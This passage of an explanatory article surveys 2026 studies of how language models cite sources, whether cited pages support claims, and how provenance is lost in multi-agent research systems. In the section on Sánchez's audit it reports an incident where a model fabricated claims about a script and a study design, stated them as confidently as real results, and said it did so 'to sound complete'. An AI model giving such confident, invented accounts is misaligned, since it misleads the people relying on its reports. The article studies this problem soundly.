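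The true share of citations that give the wrong origin could be higher or lower than this figure. Qwen may have taken Ledger's name from the same article both times and changed only the citation. As the researchers acknowledge, the added words do appear in the cartoon passage, so a model told to answer from the passages may be following its instructions. The test also doesn't catch a model that answers from memory if its citation stays the same. It does show that a few matching words can determine which passage a model cites.

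Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model, mainly by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one, R-Search, did slightly worse. The study could reliably detect only differences of about seven percentage points or more, so it may have missed a smaller improvement. The agents also had to use fixed passages instead of running their own searches. Still, there is little reason to expect such training to help, because the answer "Heath Ledger" earns the same reward whichever passage the model cites.

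### How a model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as it decided whether to add a citation. They ran each question twice, once with a sentence that answered it, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with a similar sentence about something else. They then copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other and measured whether the model now preferred to open a citation or end its sentence.

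The activity at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or disrupt the citation, even though the question was the same in both runs. The activity there seems to reflect that the document also mentions Uganda. The activity at the answer itself was not among the strongest influences on the citation. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that whether the model cites the document depends largely on matching names, perhaps in a process that runs alongside the one producing the answer. Similarly, Afendulev and colleagues found that in most of their models, much of the trace behind the source report was in place before the answer.

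When van Dort and Heuss amplified the components involved, they restored more than 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on whether the answers were correct. Citing and answering therefore seem to be at least partly separate. But van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they can't say how much the two processes overlap. Also, their relevant sentences both named Uganda and gave its capital, while the irrelevant ones did neither. A sentence about Uganda's climate would better test whether a matching name is enough to trigger a citation.

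### Does the cited page support the sentence?

For most users, the more urgent problem is that the cited page may not contain the claim at all. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write cited reports on research questions. They checked whether each link worked, and a language model judged whether the page was on the same topic as the claim and whether it supported it. The table shows results for five of the models.

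| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A user who only clicks the links will usually find a real page on the right subject, which makes unsupported claims easy to miss. But the results in the last column may be too harsh. The judge failed any claim it was uncertain about, and the software applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage. Some failures may therefore involve citations applied to sentences they were not meant to support.

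Other tests have given much higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 benchmark in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. The two studies used different models and methods, so the gap doesn't show that citations have become worse.

Comparisons within one study are more informative. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. More than 92% of the links still worked and led to relevant pages. The researchers attribute the drop to information overload. A model may also make more detailed claims after a longer search, and any one page is less likely to support them.

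### Storing a source with each claim

A system can store a source with each claim and use it to decide how firmly to state the claim, instead of attaching sources to finished sentences. In *Truth for Believable AI*, Cochinescu (2026) built such a system around Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, and tested it on 60 geographical facts. Each stored claim has a subject, an attribute and a value, such as "Kenya, capital, Nairobi", along with a confidence score and one of four source labels: the model's memory, a document store, inference, or the user.

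The software chooses the label according to which of its own routines produced the value, so it never has to ask the model. It also calculates two confidence scores, one from the probabilities of the words in the answer and one from how often eight repeated answers agree with it. It uses the lower score and the source label to decide what the system may say:

| Source | Confidence below 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.75 | 0.75 or higher |
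|---|---|---|---|
| Model's memory | decline | hedge strongly | state as fact |
| Document store | hedge strongly | hedge lightly | state as fact |
| Inference | decline | hedge strongly | hedge lightly |
| User | hedge strongly | hedge lightly | hedge lightly |

The system therefore never states an inferred claim or a user's claim as plain fact. But when it repeats a user's claim, it writes "I believe" without mentioning the user, so the reader doesn't see the source even though the store has kept it.

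Under a revision rule, the system accepts a user's correction to a stored claim if its confidence in the old value is below 0.75 or if the document store matches the correction. Otherwise it keeps the old value and logs the refusal. If it has no stored value, it accepts the user's value. In the main test, it accepted 12 of 27 true corrections to stored claims and 19 of 131 false ones. The difference between these acceptance rates depends heavily on the document store, which covered 34 of the 60 subjects and was nearly always right.

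The system admits an error only if its log contains a matching change, so all 42 acknowledged revisions necessarily passed this check. Of these, 31 produced a written admission in the form "I was wrong about X—I said u, it is v". In 10 of the 31, the system had not given the old value earlier in that conversation, so "I said" may have been false even though the log entry was genuine.

Cochinescu also compared the full system with versions that lacked one or more parts. The rate of confident false claims was 8.7% when the system stated everything as fact, about 3% with confidence thresholds but no source labels, and 1.8% with both. The labels therefore lowered the rate by 1.2 percentage points, less than the 2 points Cochinescu had set before the test as the smallest improvement that would count. Most of the benefit came from hedging or declining when confidence was low. The labels also made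 the system too cautious about good answers. The answers it hedged lightly were 96.8% accurate, and all of them were inferences or claims from the user.

The tests used one tiny model and the same 60 facts throughout, so a larger model might benefit more or less from source labels. They also involved no human readers, so it is still unknown whether people would understand the hedges or trust the system more appropriately because of them.

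### Accurate tables and invented claims

A longer task contains many statements that are not labelled in any store. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) audited flagship models from six companies on 41 finance questions. The models searched a folder of synthetic documents and had to list the files that supported each answer. Adding irrelevant documents to the folder lowered their accuracy by 4 to 18 percentage points. But after Sánchez removed two faulty questions, the drop was clearly larger than chance for only two of the six models.

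The paper also describes an incident from September 2026, when Sánchez was writing it with help from Anthropic's Fable 5, one of the models in the audit. The model presented accurate tables drawn from the experiment's result files, but in the same session it misdescribed what one of the scripts did and claimed that the paper had no test requiring long chains of look-ups. It also listed objections that hostile reviewers might raise, based on a study design it had not checked. According to Sánchez, it made these claims as confidently as it presented the measured results. After he noticed inconsistencies and checked the source documents, the model admitted that the tables were real but that it had fabricated the other claims.

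The documents show that the claims were false, and the model's admission adds little because it is another report by the model about itself. The model also said it had invented the claims "to sound complete", but it may have had no better access to its reasons than Claude 3.5 Haiku had to its method of addition. Sánchez does not use this single case to estimate how often models invent claims. The transcript is not public, although reviewers can request the record, so most readers have to rely on his judgement that the tone was the same.

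Sánchez proposes that every statement should have a receipt, a pointer that an outsider can check against a fixed file. A receipt is useful only if someone can follow it and check, because a citation can name a real file that doesn't support the statement. In this case, the numbers in the tables could have had receipts pointing to the result files. The three invented claims could not have had valid receipts, and the lack of them would have been a warning to readers, who could not tell from the tone that the claims were invented.

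### One claim through a long task

A claim can also start with a good source and lose it later. Suppose an assistant is helping a company insure a warehouse and reads in a survey, "The site manager says the roof dates from 2015. We did not check."

| Step | What the system now has | What may be lost | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read in a file | both sentences | which version of the survey it read | the file, version, page and exact words |
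| Summarised | "The roof dates from 2015." | that the manager said it and nobody checked | a link to the passage, the speaker's name and the word "unchecked" |
| Saved to memory | "Roof: 2015" | the link, and the fact that the model wrote the note | the same details, plus the note's author and date |
| Retrieved weeks later | the note, in a new prompt | the difference between an old note and new evidence | the note together with its whole record |
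| Restated | "The survey confirmed that the roof dates from 2015." | how weak the original evidence was | a link to the original passage, checked against the new wording |

The last sentence might pass a quick check because it cites a real survey that mentions both the roof and the year, but the survey confirmed nothing. If the assistant later finds both the summary and the saved note, it may also count the site manager's remark twice, or mistake its own note for something the user told it.

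*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured such losses in three research systems that divide the work among several models. A searcher summarises web pages, a researcher turns the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator writes the final report. The study compared sampled sentences from each model with the input that model had received, and counted a sentence as an error if the input did not support it, if it relied on input without a source, or if it left out citations it needed.

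In Nvidia's AI-Q, 62.0% of the sentences that summarised several search results contained an error, as did 70.8% of those in the researcher's notes. In another system, MS-Agent, the rate was 0.9% for summaries of a single document. The two systems use different models, but source information does seem to be preserved more reliably when a summary covers only one document. A language model labelled the sentences, and its labels exactly matched those of human annotators on 76% of a sample of 50.

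Hirsch and colleagues traced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to the orchestrator. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were invented content, and the rest were citation mistakes. But they counted an error against any model that used an unsourced note, even if an earlier model had dropped the source, so some of these problems may have started earlier. The share of claims supported by their citations improved by 5% when Hirsch and colleagues told the orchestrator not to use unsourced information and gave it the original snippets instead of the researcher's notes. Using the snippets helps because it removes a step where the source could be lost.

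These measurements cover single tasks, not notes that a system saves and retrieves weeks later. The risks in the later rows of the table follow from how such systems store text, but the study doesn't show how common they are.

An ordinary activity log would not be enough to prevent them. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that current records may list what a research agent did but often don't show which source supports which claim. A log might show that the assistant opened the survey at 10:02 and finished its report at 10:40, without linking the survey to the sentence about the roof. The paper calls for records that link each claim to its evidence and keep contradictions visible.

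### What a record can establish

With a complete record, an auditor could confirm that the survey was in the prompt, see what it said, and judge whether it supports the sentence in the report. The auditor could also rule out some sources, because the model can't have read a page during the task if the page was never in the prompt, although it may have learned the same fact in training.

Even with citations and stored sources, the record doesn't show what the model relied on. Suppose a model answers "Berlin" and cites a passage about Germany's capital. The prompt, answer, citation and log are the same whether the model took the answer from the passage or recalled it from training. Removing the passage doesn't show which happened if the model can answer without it.

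Cochinescu's system can accurately label a claim "retrieved" because the software looks up the value and inserts it into a fixed sentence, which leaves the model little to do. When a model writes its own answer from passages in its prompt, the software can record which passages it supplied, but not which ones the model used. And when an answer is labelled "memory", the store doesn't identify the training text behind it.

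A record of support is enough for someone who wants to know how old the roof is, because it leads back to the survey, which says "We did not check." But if the model's answer expresses agreement with the site manager, the reader also needs to know whether there is any evidence behind it besides the survey. The answer may draw on something learned in training or only repeat the survey, and a record of the model's inputs can't show which.
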